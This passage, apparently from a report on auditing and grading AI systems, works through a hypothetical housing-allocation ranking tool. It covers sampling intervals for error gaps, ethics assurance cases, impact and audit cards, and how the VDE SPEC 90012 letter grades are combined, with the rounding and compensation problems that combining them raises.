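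Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to become practical that year, and described the top two levels as not yet feasible. A housing office will not spend that much on a ranking tool, but at almost no cost it can ask its assessors to state which of the maker's claims they checked and which they took on trust.

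Limited access to data can also make an audit less accurate. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. An auditor had to estimate how far results differed between groups, using summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Although this is one of the simplest tasks in auditing, common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the auditor's errors. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation might hide disparities by supplying poor data while taking credit for its openness.

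For the housing tool, the danger is that the office deletes the language field to protect applicants' privacy, making it impossible to compare the two groups. Artificial records that imitate the real ones are another common solution, but they tend to leave out unusual cases, and members of minorities are more likely to be among these. It would be safer to let the assessors see real files at the office under a duty of confidentiality.

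### A worked example: checking 400 files

Suppose the assessors get that access. They draw 200 files at random from each language group, and experienced caseworkers rank them again without seeing the tool's ranking. They conclude that the tool ranked 18 people too low in the group that speaks another language at home, and 8 in the larger group. The calculation is short:

gap = 18/200 − 8/200 = 9% − 4% = 5 percentage points

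standard error = √(0.09 × 0.91/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) = 0.0245, or 2.45 points

95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 2.45 = about 0.2 to 9.8 points

The standard error is how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one sample to another. If the assessors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Among 800 applicants, 0.2 points is about 2 families a year and 9.8 points is about 78. Any yearly totals calculated from the two rates should therefore include the uncertainty.

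The assessors may write something like this:

> Caseworkers reviewed random samples of 200 files from applicants who speak another language at home and 200 from other applicants. They judged that the tool had ranked 9% of the first sample too low, compared with 4% of the second. The gap is 5 percentage points (95% interval: 0.2 to 9.8). This is evidence that the tool serves the first group worse, but it does not establish how much worse or why.

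They may not write that the tool discriminates because of language, since the sample cannot show what caused the gap. They also may not write that the gap is small, although a gap of 0.2 points would be. They should disclose that if the caseworkers had judged just one of the 18 files differently, the interval would have run from −0.2 to 9.2 and included zero.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the groups fare equally well. If the assessors had checked only 100 files from each group and found 9 and 4 errors, the error rates would still be 9% and 4%, but the interval for the difference would run from −1.8 to 11.8 percentage points. The maker could then announce that an independent check had found "no statistically significant difference". A maker that wants a favorable result therefore has a reason to pay for a small sample.

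How assessors divide the sample also matters. If they had drawn 400 files from the whole pile, about 320 would have come from the larger group and 80 from the smaller one. With the same error rates, the interval would have been about −1.6 to 11.6. Zaccour and colleagues cite research showing that small samples are most harmful when the groups are unequal in size, and note that auditors have commonly reported single figures without an interval.

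To halve the margin of error, the assessors would need four times as many files, or 800 from each group, which is all the applications the smaller group submits in a year. If the office wants to know only about this year's applicants, and not how the tool performs in general, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 9.3, because the assessors have already checked a quarter of the smaller group's applications for the year.

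The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for caseworkers' mistakes or facts that applicants left out of the form, which could make the true gap larger. Interviews or home visits with a few dozen applicants from the smaller group would show how often these mistakes and omissions occur.

### Recording ethical reasoning so that others can contest it

People have to decide whether the office may use the tool, because the sample does not settle it. Others can challenge their decision only if they know which options were available and why one was chosen. *capAI*, a procedure from March 2022 for checking systems against what was then the draft EU AI Act, requires an explicit statement wherever a decision involves a trade-off. Access to its internal review protocol is restricted, while a public scorecard summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance. The restriction protects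 trade secrets, but a tenants' association can't contest a trade-off that appears only in the restricted document. *Ethical Assurance* suggests presenting the same reasoning in layers, with sensitive evidence for independent auditors and a plain-language version for everyone else.

One format for such reasoning is the assurance case, which comes from safety engineering. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led the UK offshore industry to adopt safety cases, structured arguments that an installation is acceptably safe. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) applies the format to ethics. An ethics assurance case starts with a top claim, such as that a certain use of a product is ethically acceptable. Whoever writes the case breaks this claim into sub-claims specific enough for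 evidence to support directly. *E-LENS* (2025) treats such a case as the basis for certification decisions, and IEEE's certification programme has a related document, the Case for Ethics.

The link between evidence and claim needs support too. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work influenced assurance cases, called this support the "warrant". In an example from *Ethical Assurance*, you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is at the door, which is reasonable only if you expect your friend at that time. Similarly, the maker of the housing tool might cite the low number of appeals from the smaller language group as evidence that its members are ranked fairly. That follows only if they know their ranks and can write an appeal. This assumption is probably false, which is easy to see once the maker has to state it.

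The Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform is free software for building these arguments. *Fair by design* (2024) describes it as mainly of interest to developers, although affected people can use it too. Besides claims and evidence, users can record assumptions, justifications, and strategies, which group related claims. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the platform to a digital twin of UK airspace, a computer model that imitates real air traffic.

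#### The pattern of Porter and colleagues

Porter and colleagues provide a reusable template. They consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if affected people "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". People may still object, as long as their objections are not reasonable.

The author of a case first argues that the system benefits identified groups, that it causes no unjustified harm, and that it does not unduly restrict people's autonomy. Each argument produces a table of who gains or bears what. The author then combines the tables to argue that the distribution is just, in three steps:

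1. Rule out unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for a minimal benefit must get compensation.
2. Check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.
3. Bring affected people and experts from several fields together to go back and forth between their judgements about the case, general principles and practical facts, until all of them can accept the distribution.

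Transparency supports the whole argument, since nobody can assess the claims without enough accurate and relevant information.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imagined robotaxi service. Pedestrians put at risk by the taxis must get something in return, such as cleaner air, and taxi drivers who lose their jobs need compensation or retraining. Porter and colleagues had not yet tried the template on a real system, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of the items, such as psychological harm or limits on autonomy. Whoever negotiates hardest could also gain an unfair advantage in the third step. Porter and colleagues recommend strong representation of the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on its purpose.

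#### A sketch for the housing tool

The top claim should have clear limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI that acts in the physical world, recommends naming the version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable level of risk. "The tool is fair" would therefore be a poor top claim. A draft by the housing office might instead begin:

> For the next twelve months, this office may use version 3 of the tool to rank all 4,000 applications, provided that a caseworker reads every application from anyone who speaks another language at home, whatever its rank.

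The office could support this with four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: the tool ranks fewer people too low than caseworkers did alone | 200 errors a year instead of 240 | The total hides a rise from 48 to 72 in the smaller group |
| Harm: with the extra reading, the smaller group's error rate will not exceed the old 6% | None yet; without the reading, the sample shows 9% | Caseworkers may not notice what the form leaves out |
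| Autonomy: applicants can find out their rank and have it corrected | The office's standard letter; a log of corrections | The letter exists in one language only |
| Justice: no group bears a risk without a benefit | The three claims above | Depends entirely on the extra reading |

It should also record what it decided against and who disagreed:

The office considered using the tool only for the 3,200 applicants who speak the main language at home and letting caseworkers rank the other 800. It expects this would produce 176 errors instead of 200, but it rejected the option because it has found no fair way to merge the two lists and its lawyers doubt that the law allows it to treat applicants differently by language.

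**Dissenting view.** The tenants' association would have chosen the rejected alternative. It argues that merging two lists is a practical problem that the office has not tried to solve. It also argues that the extra reading, like the rejected alternative, treats applicants differently by language, so the legal argument counts against both options. It would change its mind if a three-month trial showed that the extra reading cuts the error rate to 6%.

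In this draft, the most important sub-claim has no evidence. If the extra reading fails, the smaller group bears a higher risk and may gain nothing, which violates the first of the three justice steps. A councillor can find this gap in the table within a minute, but could miss it in a long report with separate chapters on accuracy and oversight. The association's point about the legal argument is also good, and the office would have to answer it.

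Porter and colleagues hope that the participants will agree. A housing office may have to decide without agreement, so the record of dissent matters. It is especially useful when dissenters explain what would change their minds, because the office then knows which evidence to collect next.

### Impact assessment cards

Few applicants will read an assurance case. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short card can tell people what they need to know. They first held three focus groups with 12 developers, compliance experts and members of the public, who set requirements and sketched their own cards. The resulting card gives a system's purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act. It pairs each risk with a countermeasure, marks which groups each risk and benefit affects, and lists the data, the models' accuracy and where to report problems.

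The researchers then recruited 235 people in the United States for an online experiment. Each participant read a card about one system and a full report about the other, and after each document wrote an email recommending or opposing that system. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Two members of the research team rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

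| Report → card | Developers (65) | Compliance experts (65) | General public (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average email quality (1–5) | 2.17 → 3.53 | 2.31 → 3.59 | 1.91 → 2.92 |
| Average time | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s |
| Usability (0–100) | 59 → 67 | 58 → 69 | 49 → 63 |
| Share who preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The card had a large effect on the quality of the emails. Members of the public who used it wrote better emails on average than compliance experts who used the report. Participants' self-reported expertise made no significant difference.

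However, the researchers wrote both the card and the report they compared it with, and a better report might have narrowed the difference. The raters gave high marks to emails that covered risks, benefits, data and countermeasures, which are much the same as the card's headings. They judged how well people justified a recommendation, not whether it was right, so a card with a false accuracy figure could have produced emails that scored equally well. Some participants also found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues do not see it as a replacement for a detailed report.

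They also drew up an example card for a housing benefit assistant but did not test it in the experiment. For the housing tool, a card could show the two error rates, the interval and the dissenting view, with a link to the full case. The card would have to be available in the languages the 800 applicants speak.

### Audit cards

While an impact assessment card describes the product, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record of the audit itself, so that readers can judge how much to rely on it. The record covers six features: who conducted the audit, what they audited, how they did it, what access they had, how independent they were, and who reviewed their work. For each feature, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

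To see how much of this auditors already disclose, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025. A report got 2 points for thorough information on a feature, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The table gives the average scores beside what a card for the housing assessment might contain:

| Feature | Possible entry for the housing tool | Average score of the 20 reports |
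|---|---|---|
| Who | Two data analysts and a former caseworker, none of whom speaks the applicants' other languages | 0.75 |
| What | Version 3, as this office uses it; the findings lapse if the maker retrains the model or changes the form | 1.25 |
| How | Random samples of 200 files from each group; the checkers did not see the tool's ranking | 1.15 |
| Access | Files and scores but not the model's weights; six weeks | 0.35 |
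| Integrity | The office chose and paid the assessors; the maker could correct facts but not conclusions | 0.15 |
| Review | An outside statistician checked the calculations; the tenants' association commented on a draft | 1.10 |

The reports were weakest on the information a reader most needs to judge an auditor's independence. Only 3 of the 20 described how the organisation chose its auditors, the auditors' conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these details mostly concerned people hired as a human comparison group. Only 7 described the auditors' access and resources, and none stated when its findings would become obsolete. Governance rules do little to change this. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and 2 about access.

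Staufer and colleagues scored reports on what they disclosed, not on the quality of the evaluation. Auditors who stated that nobody had reviewed their work and explained why would get full marks for review. A complete audit card can therefore describe a poor audit, though a reader would be able to tell. Filling one in also takes time that small teams may prefer to spend on testing, although six lines would be enough for the housing tool.

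### When a good argument is wrong

A skilled author can make a weak case look strong. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. An independent review, quoted in *Ethical Assurance*, described it as "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers, and found that writing it had become a "tick-box" exercise. An ethics case seems even more open to this problem, because an unfair ranking is less obvious than a crash and can go unnoticed for years while people are reassured by the document.

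*Ethical Assurance* replies that an explicit argument is easier to attack than a general assurance of good intentions, so critics are more likely to find its gaps. That is true if critics have access to the case and time to read it. A company can also hide a defect in a large volume of evidence. *Ethical Assurance* concedes that even in safety engineering there is no conclusive evidence that assurance cases improve results, partly because disasters are too rare for meaningful statistics and partly because industries write their cases so differently.

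The objection is a good reason not to let the author of a case also be its judge. An assurance case offers defeasible reasons, which means that new evidence can overturn them. A reviewer's job is to search for that evidence, and in the housing case there are several places to look:

- **Evidence against a claim.** Successful appeals, complaints to councillors and records from homeless shelters may reveal urgent families whom the tool ranked low.
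- **Faults in the evidence.** The caseworkers who checked the files may have seen the tool's ranks after all, or the maker may have tested version 2.
- **Faults in the link between them.** The log may show that caseworkers opened every file from the smaller group, as promised, but for an average of 20 seconds each.

Reviewers should also ask whether several pieces of evidence share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering whether it is independent. The maker's test, the model's consistent scores and the caseworkers' file check all rely on what applicants wrote on the form. All three might suggest that the tool works well for the smaller group, yet miss a damp bedroom that nobody mentioned. One home visit with an interpreter could be stronger evidence than all three combined.

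Reviewers can also compare the finished case with its first outline. *Ethical Assurance* recommends drafting the argument at the start of a project, with the evidence the team expects to collect, and revising it as the work proceeds. If the outline listed home visits and the final version cites only a file check, the reviewer should ask whether the visits were left out because they were too expensive or because somebody disliked the results.

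The review should end with a list of the searches the reviewer made, including those that found nothing. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a short list of doubts means the case is strong or the reviewer didn't search thoroughly.

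## Turning findings into graded results

A full assessment under VDE SPEC 90012, the German specification based on the VCIO model, produces up to 53 letters, one for each indicator. A housing office comparing ten products would have to read up to 530 of them. Buyers therefore want a few grades they can read quickly. Someone has to decide how to combine the letters into those grades, and that decision can change a product's grade even if the product stays the same.

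### The VDE scoring rule

Hauschke and Hildebrandt combine letter grades in two stages. Assessors first grade each criterion based on its indicators, then grade each value based on its criteria. Assessors do not combine the five value grades into a total.

A grade of A scores 0 and each step down adds one point, up to 6 for a G. Lower scores are better.

To grade a criterion, assessors proceed as follows:

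1. Leave out indicators that do not apply to the product. If two indicators are alternative ways to achieve the same aim, keep the one with the better letter.
2. If the product has several sub-systems, such as several models or data sets, use the worst letter that any of them gets on each indicator.
3. If a negative anchor indicator has a G, give the whole criterion a G and stop.
4. Otherwise, if a positive anchor indicator has an A, give the whole criterion an A and stop.
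5. Otherwise, average the scores of all remaining indicators, round the result and turn it back into a letter.

A negative anchor is a necessary condition for meeting the criterion, and a positive anchor is a sufficient one. An anchor that does not determine whether the criterion is met counts as an ordinary score.

The grade for a value is the unweighted average of its criteria, rounded, with no anchors at this level. According to the text, assessors should divide by the number of indicators, but this appears to be a slip. A product with a G on all three fairness criteria would then score 18/12, or 1.5, and get a C. Dividing by the number of criteria gives 18/3, or 6, which is a G.

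The rounding rule is also unclear. Assessors have to round "to the next integer", which could mean the nearest whole number or the next one up. Hauschke and Hildebrandt's example, in which an A and a B average 0.5 and become a B, fits both readings. They probably meant the nearest whole number, since they also call the result a "rounded average". The calculations below use that reading unless otherwise noted.

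### The housing tool's transparency grade

One of the four transparency criteria is intelligibility. Suppose the assessors of the housing tool record these levels:

| Indicator | Finding | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the maker choose the most intelligible model that can do the job? | It compared several models, chose the most intelligible one and published its reasons | A | 0 |
| How well can the tool explain its output? | Caseworkers can see the reasons for a single rank, but not how the whole model works | B | 1 |
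| Does the screen inform its users adequately? | The maker tested it with some groups of caseworkers | B | 1 |
| Do the explanations inform affected people adequately? | The letter to applicants suits only those who read the main language | D | 3 |

The average is 5/4, or 1.25, which is a B if rounded to the nearest whole number and a C if rounded up. Two careful assessors who agree on every fact could therefore publish different grades because they round differently.

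If the maker translates the letter and tests it with several groups of applicants, the last indicator could rise from D to B. The average would fall to 0.75, but the grade would still be B. For the 800 applicants who speak another language at home, the new letter might be the most useful improvement of the year, yet it would not change the label. If averages were rounded up, the new letter would raise the grade from C to B, but a product with one B and all its other indicators at A would also be graded B.

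Suppose the other three transparency criteria get a D for documentation of the data, a B for documentation of the system and a C for outside access. Together with the B for intelligibility, they average 1.75, so the tool gets a C for transparency. It would also get a C if the assessors rounded up throughout, so the ambiguity doesn't change the grade here.

Rounding twice can affect a grade too. Suppose a value has three criteria, each with two indicators, and the product gets B and C, B and C, and A and B. The criteria average 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which round to C, C and B, and the value gets a C. Averaging the six indicator grades directly gives 1.17, which would be a B. People who automate the calculation should also check how their software rounds halves. Python's built-in rounding function turns 0.5 into 0, so an A and a B would produce an A, contrary to the example in the standard.

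### How good scores hide bad ones

Averaging lets good scores offset a bad one, an effect called compensation. Suppose the first three intelligibility indicators got an A and the explanations for applicants got a G. The average would be 6/4, or 1.5, and the criterion would get a C. If the indicator for explanations were a negative anchor, the criterion would get a G.

Anchors prevent compensation, but they can also make a criterion's grade drop sharply. With three As and an F on the anchor, the average is 1.25 and the criterion gets a B. If the F becomes a G, the criterion drops five letters to a G. That is reasonable if the line between F and G is clear, for example between some protection and none. If assessors could easily disagree about which side of the line a product is on, a small difference of opinion could cause that drop.

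The tables in VDE SPEC 90012 mark only one indicator as an anchor, a positive one for anonymity. If a maker can justify that its data contain no personal information, the criterion on protecting personal data gets an A regardless of the other indicators. This makes sense because attackers cannot extract personal information that is not there. But the tables mark no negative anchor, so there is no indicator to which the rule against hiding a serious failure applies.

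One of the three criteria for the privacy grade has a single indicator, which is whether the organisation complies with the General Data Protection Regulation. A violation means a G for that criterion, but if the other two get an A, privacy as a whole averages 2 and gets a C. So an organisation that breaks data protection law can earn a respectable grade for privacy, which seems hard to defend.

Fairness combines criteria that have even less to do with each other:

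| Fairness criterion | Number of indicators | Weight of each indicator in the fairness grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness during development | 7 | About 5% |
| Working and supply-chain conditions | 2 | About 17% |
| Ecological sustainability | 3 | About 11% |

A maker with a G for fairness during development and an A for the other two criteria gets a C. It may have no definition of fairness, no metrics and no analysis of bias in its data, but its renewable energy and well-monitored suppliers make up for this in the grade. These do benefit people, but not the applicants whom the tool might rank unfairly.

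Compensation and rounding can together give a product an A for fairness even if its maker never examined its data for harmful bias. Suppose the maker gets an A on every other fairness indicator. Fairness during development then averages 6/7, or 0.86, which rounds to a B. That B and two As average 0.33, which rounds to an A.

The rounded weights in the table come from the number of indicators under each criterion, so they change when an indicator does not apply. If nobody outside the company labelled the training data, one of the two supply-chain indicators drops out and the other makes up a third of the fairness grade, seven times as much as the analysis of bias. Probably nobody would have chosen that ratio on purpose. Weighting criteria equally is also a choice, and it can produce odd results when they have such different numbers of indicators.

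#### Adding the office's own criterion

The housing office's own criterion measures a result, whereas the indicators for fairness during development mainly concern what a maker has considered and documented. The tool gets an E on the office's criterion because the share of urgent households it misses differs by 14 points between the two language groups.

Suppose the maker gets a B for fairness during development and an A for each of the two other criteria in the standard. These average 0.33, so the tool gets an A for fairness. If the office adds its own criterion and the tool gets an E on it, the average rises to 1.25 and the tool gets a B. The E is the most important finding in the assessment, but it lowers the grade by one letter, and a councillor who sees only the B will probably not suspect a problem.

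### What an average assumes about the letters

The letter grades are ordered, so a B is better than a C. Averaging them also assumes that the step from A to B is the same size as the step from F to G, and that a B on one indicator is exactly as good as a B on another.

The indicator on the origin of data shows how much the first assumption can matter. A maker that drops from full datasheets (A) to general information (D) loses three points, and so does one that drops from general information to no documentation at all (G). The two losses may be equally serious, but they are equal in points only because the indicator has no E or F grade.

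Two products can change places when the numbers change, even if the order of the letters stays the same. Suppose one product gets two Cs and another gets an A and an E:

| Scores for A to G | Two Cs | An A and an E | Better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 (VDE) | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 | 3 | 5 | The one with two Cs |
| 0, 6, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 9 | 6 | The one with an A and an E |

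On the second scale, each step down counts more than the one before, which suits harms that become much worse towards the bottom. On the third, the first step down from an A counts most. The letters themselves don't determine which scale is right. The same problem arises when someone averages grades from any other ordered scale, such as the 1 to 5 of IEEE's certification programme or the five colours of the Impact-AI method.

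The median, or middle score, uses only the order of the letters, so it avoids this assumption. However, it makes compensation worse because it ignores extreme scores. For example, the median of A, A, A and G is A.

Averaging is still defensible. Teachers average school grades although nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal, and the results are useful for rough comparisons. If most indicators agree, almost any reasonable scale gives a similar grade. The assumption of equal steps does the most damage when a product has both very good and very bad letters, which is also when compensation is most troubling.

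### Other ways to combine the scores

In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group, which developed the VCIO model, recommended against averaging indicator scores. School grades are often averaged, so that a D in one maths test and a B in another make a C. The group preferred the approach used in water quality ratings, where too much phosphate lowers the rating however good the salt level is, and it wanted to define minimum requirements for every grade. It argued that all indicators are necessary for an ethical system, so none can make up for another. For example, checking a system for bias has no effect if its maker does nothing about the bias it finds.

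VDE SPEC 90012, published two years later, uses an average, even though one of its two authors, Andreas Hauschke, had belonged to the group. This is possibly because an average is much easier to specify. The group expected that setting minimum requirements would take extensive negotiation with all stakeholders.

The group's argument is convincing for checking and correcting bias, because one is useless without the other. It is less convincing for largely unrelated indicators, since a ranking tool that runs on coal power can still rank applicants fairly. The group concedes in a footnote that indicators can interact in different ways, including compensation and "killer" effects, in which one failure ruins the whole.

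The choice of rule can decide which product wins. Suppose a rival to the housing tool gets a C on all four of the office's fairness criteria:

| Rule | Housing tool (E, B, A, A) | Rival (C, C, C, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | B | C |
| Average in which the office's own criterion counts for half | C | C |
| Worst score counts | E | C |
| Minimum floor: no criterion below C | Fails | Passes |
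| Profile without a total | E, B, A, A | C, C, C, C |

**Weights** let an office state openly what matters most to it, but they reduce compensation without eliminating it. With half the total weight on the office's own criterion, the housing tool averages 2.17 and gets a C. The office would have to give that criterion about 86% of the weight to bring the fairness grade down to an E, and the other criteria would then hardly count. Weights also encourage lobbying, because a maker that knows its weak points can argue for small weights on them.

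**Using the worst score as the grade** stops good scores from offsetting bad ones and needs no assumption about the distance between letters. But the more indicators there are, the more likely it is that at least one is bad, or that an assessor has made a mistake. If assessors wrongly recorded a G on 5% of indicators, a product with 12 fairness indicators would have a 46% chance of at least one undeserved G. The rule also gives the maker no reason to improve anything except its worst result.

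VDE SPEC 90012 uses this rule for sub-systems. Suppose the maker of the housing tool had excellent datasheets for two of the three towns that supplied its data and none for the third. The tool would get a G for the origin of its data. The maker could raise this to an A by leaving out the third town, but if most of the applicants who speak another language at home live there, the model would then have less data about the people it already serves worst.

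**Minimum floors** work like the worst-score rule if every criterion has the same floor, but they are more useful when the floors differ. The housing office could require at least a C on its own criterion and an A on compliance with data protection law, but accept an F for energy reports. MISSION KI, the German standard for lower-risk AI, bases its floors on how much protection each use needs.

Whether a product passes can depend on whether the floor applies to each criterion or to each value. In one passage of the OECD entry on MISSION KI, every criterion must reach its minimum, and in another, every value must. The housing tool has an E on one fairness criterion but a B for fairness as a value, so it would fail a floor of B for each criterion and pass a floor of B for each value. If a buyer sets a floor only for the final grade, high scores can still offset low ones.

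The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledges that, with floors, a maker that has reached a B on every indicator gains nothing from improving just one. The group suggests adding a "+" to a value's grade when a certain number of its indicators are better than required.

**A profile without a total** avoids the problem of combining scores but leaves readers to weigh the results themselves. That suits a housing office with time to study four letter grades per value, but it suits a shopper less well. Even an official may combine the grades mentally, perhaps giving the most weight to the first one.

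For the housing tool, a mixture seems best. The office could set minimum standards for legal compliance and measured harm to applicants, then average the remaining criteria to compare the products that pass. An A for renewable energy could help decide between two acceptable tools, but it could not make up for overlooking urgent households.

### Testing how firm a grade is

Before anyone publishes a grade, assessors should find out how easily it changes. This takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet. For the intelligibility criterion, with its levels of A, B, B and D, the results are:

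| Change | Average | Nearest whole number | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | B | C |
| Any indicator one level worse | 1.5 | C | C |
| The D one level better | 1 | B | B |
| The A does not apply after all | 1.67 | C | C |
| One B does not apply after all | 1.33 | B | C |
| The D does not apply after all | 0.67 | B | B |
| Explanations for applicants count double | 1.6 | C | C |

The tool gets a B, but it would get a C if another assessor judged a single indicator one level lower. The assessors could describe the result as "B, close to C", which gives a buyer more information than the letter alone.

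The tool's C for transparency is more stable. Its four criteria average 1.75, and raising or lowering any one of them by a letter would not change the grade.

A maker can gain a lot from leaving out an indicator. A product with indicator grades of A, A, A and G gets a C overall. If the maker persuades the assessors that the last indicator does not apply, the product gets an A. Hauschke and Hildebrandt mark the indicators that assessors may skip and explain some of the conditions. But they also write more generally that indicators can be left out if they do not apply to the product, which leaves room for argument. Assessors should publish each omission with a reason.

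#### From uncertain evidence to a range of grades

When an indicator's letter is uncertain, assessors can record the best and worst letters consistent with the evidence and calculate the grade for each.

The office's own fairness criterion is an extreme case. The 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true gap could fall in the range for an A (up to 5 points), a C (up to 10) or an E (more than 10), leaving aside the office's other condition that neither group does worse than before. If assessors treat the interval as a probability distribution, the chances are roughly 12% for an A, 18% for a C and 70% for an E.

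These possibilities lead to the following fairness grades when the other three criteria have a B, an A and an A:

| Grade on the office's own criterion | Approximate chance | Average of the four criteria | Fairness grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0.25 | A |
| C | 18% | 0.75 | B |
| E | 70% | 1.25 | B |

The fairness grade is therefore a B with a probability of about 88%, even though the assessors know very little about the gap itself. Averaging has hidden the uncertainty, just as it hides a bad score, by mixing it with three results that nobody doubts. If the worst score counted instead, the range would be much wider, from B to E, and readers would see that the office needs more home visits.

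If several indicators are uncertain, a grade that assumes the worst letter for each one is too pessimistic, because the assessors are unlikely to have been too generous every time. They could instead use a computer to draw a letter for each indicator many times, according to its probability, and report how often each grade comes up. But this works only if the errors are independent. If every indicator relies on the same incomplete application forms, all of them may be wrong in the same direction, which makes the worst-case grade more realistic.

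When evidence is missing, a fair compromise is to extend the grade range down to G until the maker supplies it. This gives the maker a reason to provide evidence without telling readers that the product has failed. If assessors instead left out whatever nobody had measured, a maker could improve its grade by not measuring, and if they always gave a G, they might condemn a good product.

### Letters on a label

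The AI Ethics Impact Group recommends five to seven levels for its A to G label, because fewer would not separate products well and more would make the label hard to read at a glance. An A means the product fulfils the value completely or almost completely.

The label doesn't depend on how a product is used, so the group adds a risk matrix to determine which grades each use requires. One axis shows how serious the potential harm is. The other shows how much people depend on the decision, which includes whether a human checks it, whether people can switch to another system and whether they can challenge the outcome. The matrix has five classes. Systems in class 0 need no rating, and class 4 covers uses for which nobody should employ AI, such as autonomous weapons. For the classes in between, the group suggests rules such as requiring a class 2 system to get at least a B for every value.

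The housing tool would probably be in class 2 or 3, because a wrong rank can do lasting harm and applicants cannot go to a competing housing office. The tool would fail the example rule because of its C for transparency. Its fairness grade would be good enough under the VDE average, despite the E. The group's own method sets minimum requirements for every grade, so it would be more likely to catch this.

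VDE SPEC 90012 keeps the letters and the idea of a label but leaves out environmental sustainability as a separate value. The OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label*, a catalogue entry on the specification, notes that both makers and independent certifiers can use the method, so a buyer who sees a B should ask who awarded it. The specification also allows a component's maker to prove the component's grades separately. A company that builds the component into a product can then use those grades without rechecking them. This saves work, but a language model's explanations might be clear to engineers and still not be clear to applicants.

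#### The algo-score proposal

In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published an updated proposal for "algo-scores" by Gemma Galdon Clavell. The proposal is part of the *AI auditing* project and does not necessarily reflect the board's views. It builds on two labels that European shoppers already know.

The Nutri-Score food label gives a product up to 10 points each for energy, sugar, saturated fat and salt, then subtracts up to 5 points each for fruit and vegetables, fibre and protein. The result lies between −15 and 40 and determines a letter from A to E. Fibre can therefore partly offset sugar in a cereal's score. Galdon Clavell rejects this model for AI because she expects many people would not accept good practices as compensation for bad ones.

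She prefers the energy label, but notes that it relies on agreed units such as watts, which do not exist for the ethics of AI. Her solution is to award letters for completed tasks and documents at three levels:

| Level | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|
| Governance | A data protection officer, compliance with standards, impact assessments |
| Fairness and performance of the model | Datasheets, fairness and accuracy metrics, experimental testing |
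| Monitoring after release | Regular bias audits, incident reports, ways to obtain redress |

A maker can also earn one to three plus signs on any letter. It might get them if an independent auditor has verified its information, if users can read the source documents, or if outside researchers have access to the data.

The approach rewards monitoring after release, which many makers neglect. But like other criteria based on documents, it reveals little about results. The maker of the housing tool could run a bias audit every year, find the same 14-point gap each time and still earn the points for completing it. Galdon Clavell's proposal is a sketch that does not specify which tasks earn which letter or how the three levels combine. It is therefore unclear whether an office's good score on governance could make up for a bad one on monitoring, which is the kind of compensation she objects to.

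The plus signs might also confuse buyers, who cannot know whether a C+++ is better than a B. The EU began to drop the plus classes from its energy labels in 2021 because so many appliances had reached the top classes that the label no longer separated them well. Unlike those on the old energy labels, several of Galdon Clavell's plus signs show how far outsiders can check the grade, but this information would be more useful as a separate mark. Buyers could then tell a B that the maker awarded itself from a B that an auditor confirmed.

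She also observes that the AI Ethics Impact Group's label does not seem to have been widely adopted, partly because incentives are weak and partly because the label is far from what the law requires. A label therefore needs more than a mature scoring rule to succeed.

### Comparability and false precision

Even rough grades help buyers who would otherwise not compare products at all. An official with ten offers and one afternoon can't study 53 indicators for each, and without grades might choose the cheapest tool or the best-known brand. A shared letter scale also lets an office state its requirements in a tender and lets makers see where they lag behind competitors.

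The same overall grade can describe very different products. With four indicators and seven levels, there are 2,401 possible patterns, and 121 of them average out to a B. One is B, B, B, B, a product that is good on every indicator. Another is A, A, A, F, a product with a serious defect. A correctly calculated B can therefore mislead buyers into treating the two products as equal.

Products that are almost the same can also get different grades. The housing tool gets a B for intelligibility with A, B, B and D. A rival with B, B, C and C averages 1.5 and gets a C, though its total differs by only one point. If the rival's last C is for its letter to applicants, it gives people in the smaller language group a better explanation than the housing tool does, despite its worse grade.

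A decimal fairness score such as 1.25 looks like a precise measurement, but it rests on judgements, for example about whether a maker has examined "most" or "some" of the groups its product affects. Murphy and Matthews (2026) observe in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that current industry methods rely heavily on subjective judgement. Adding up judgements does not make them objective, although it can make disagreements easier to find if assessors publish the individual scores.

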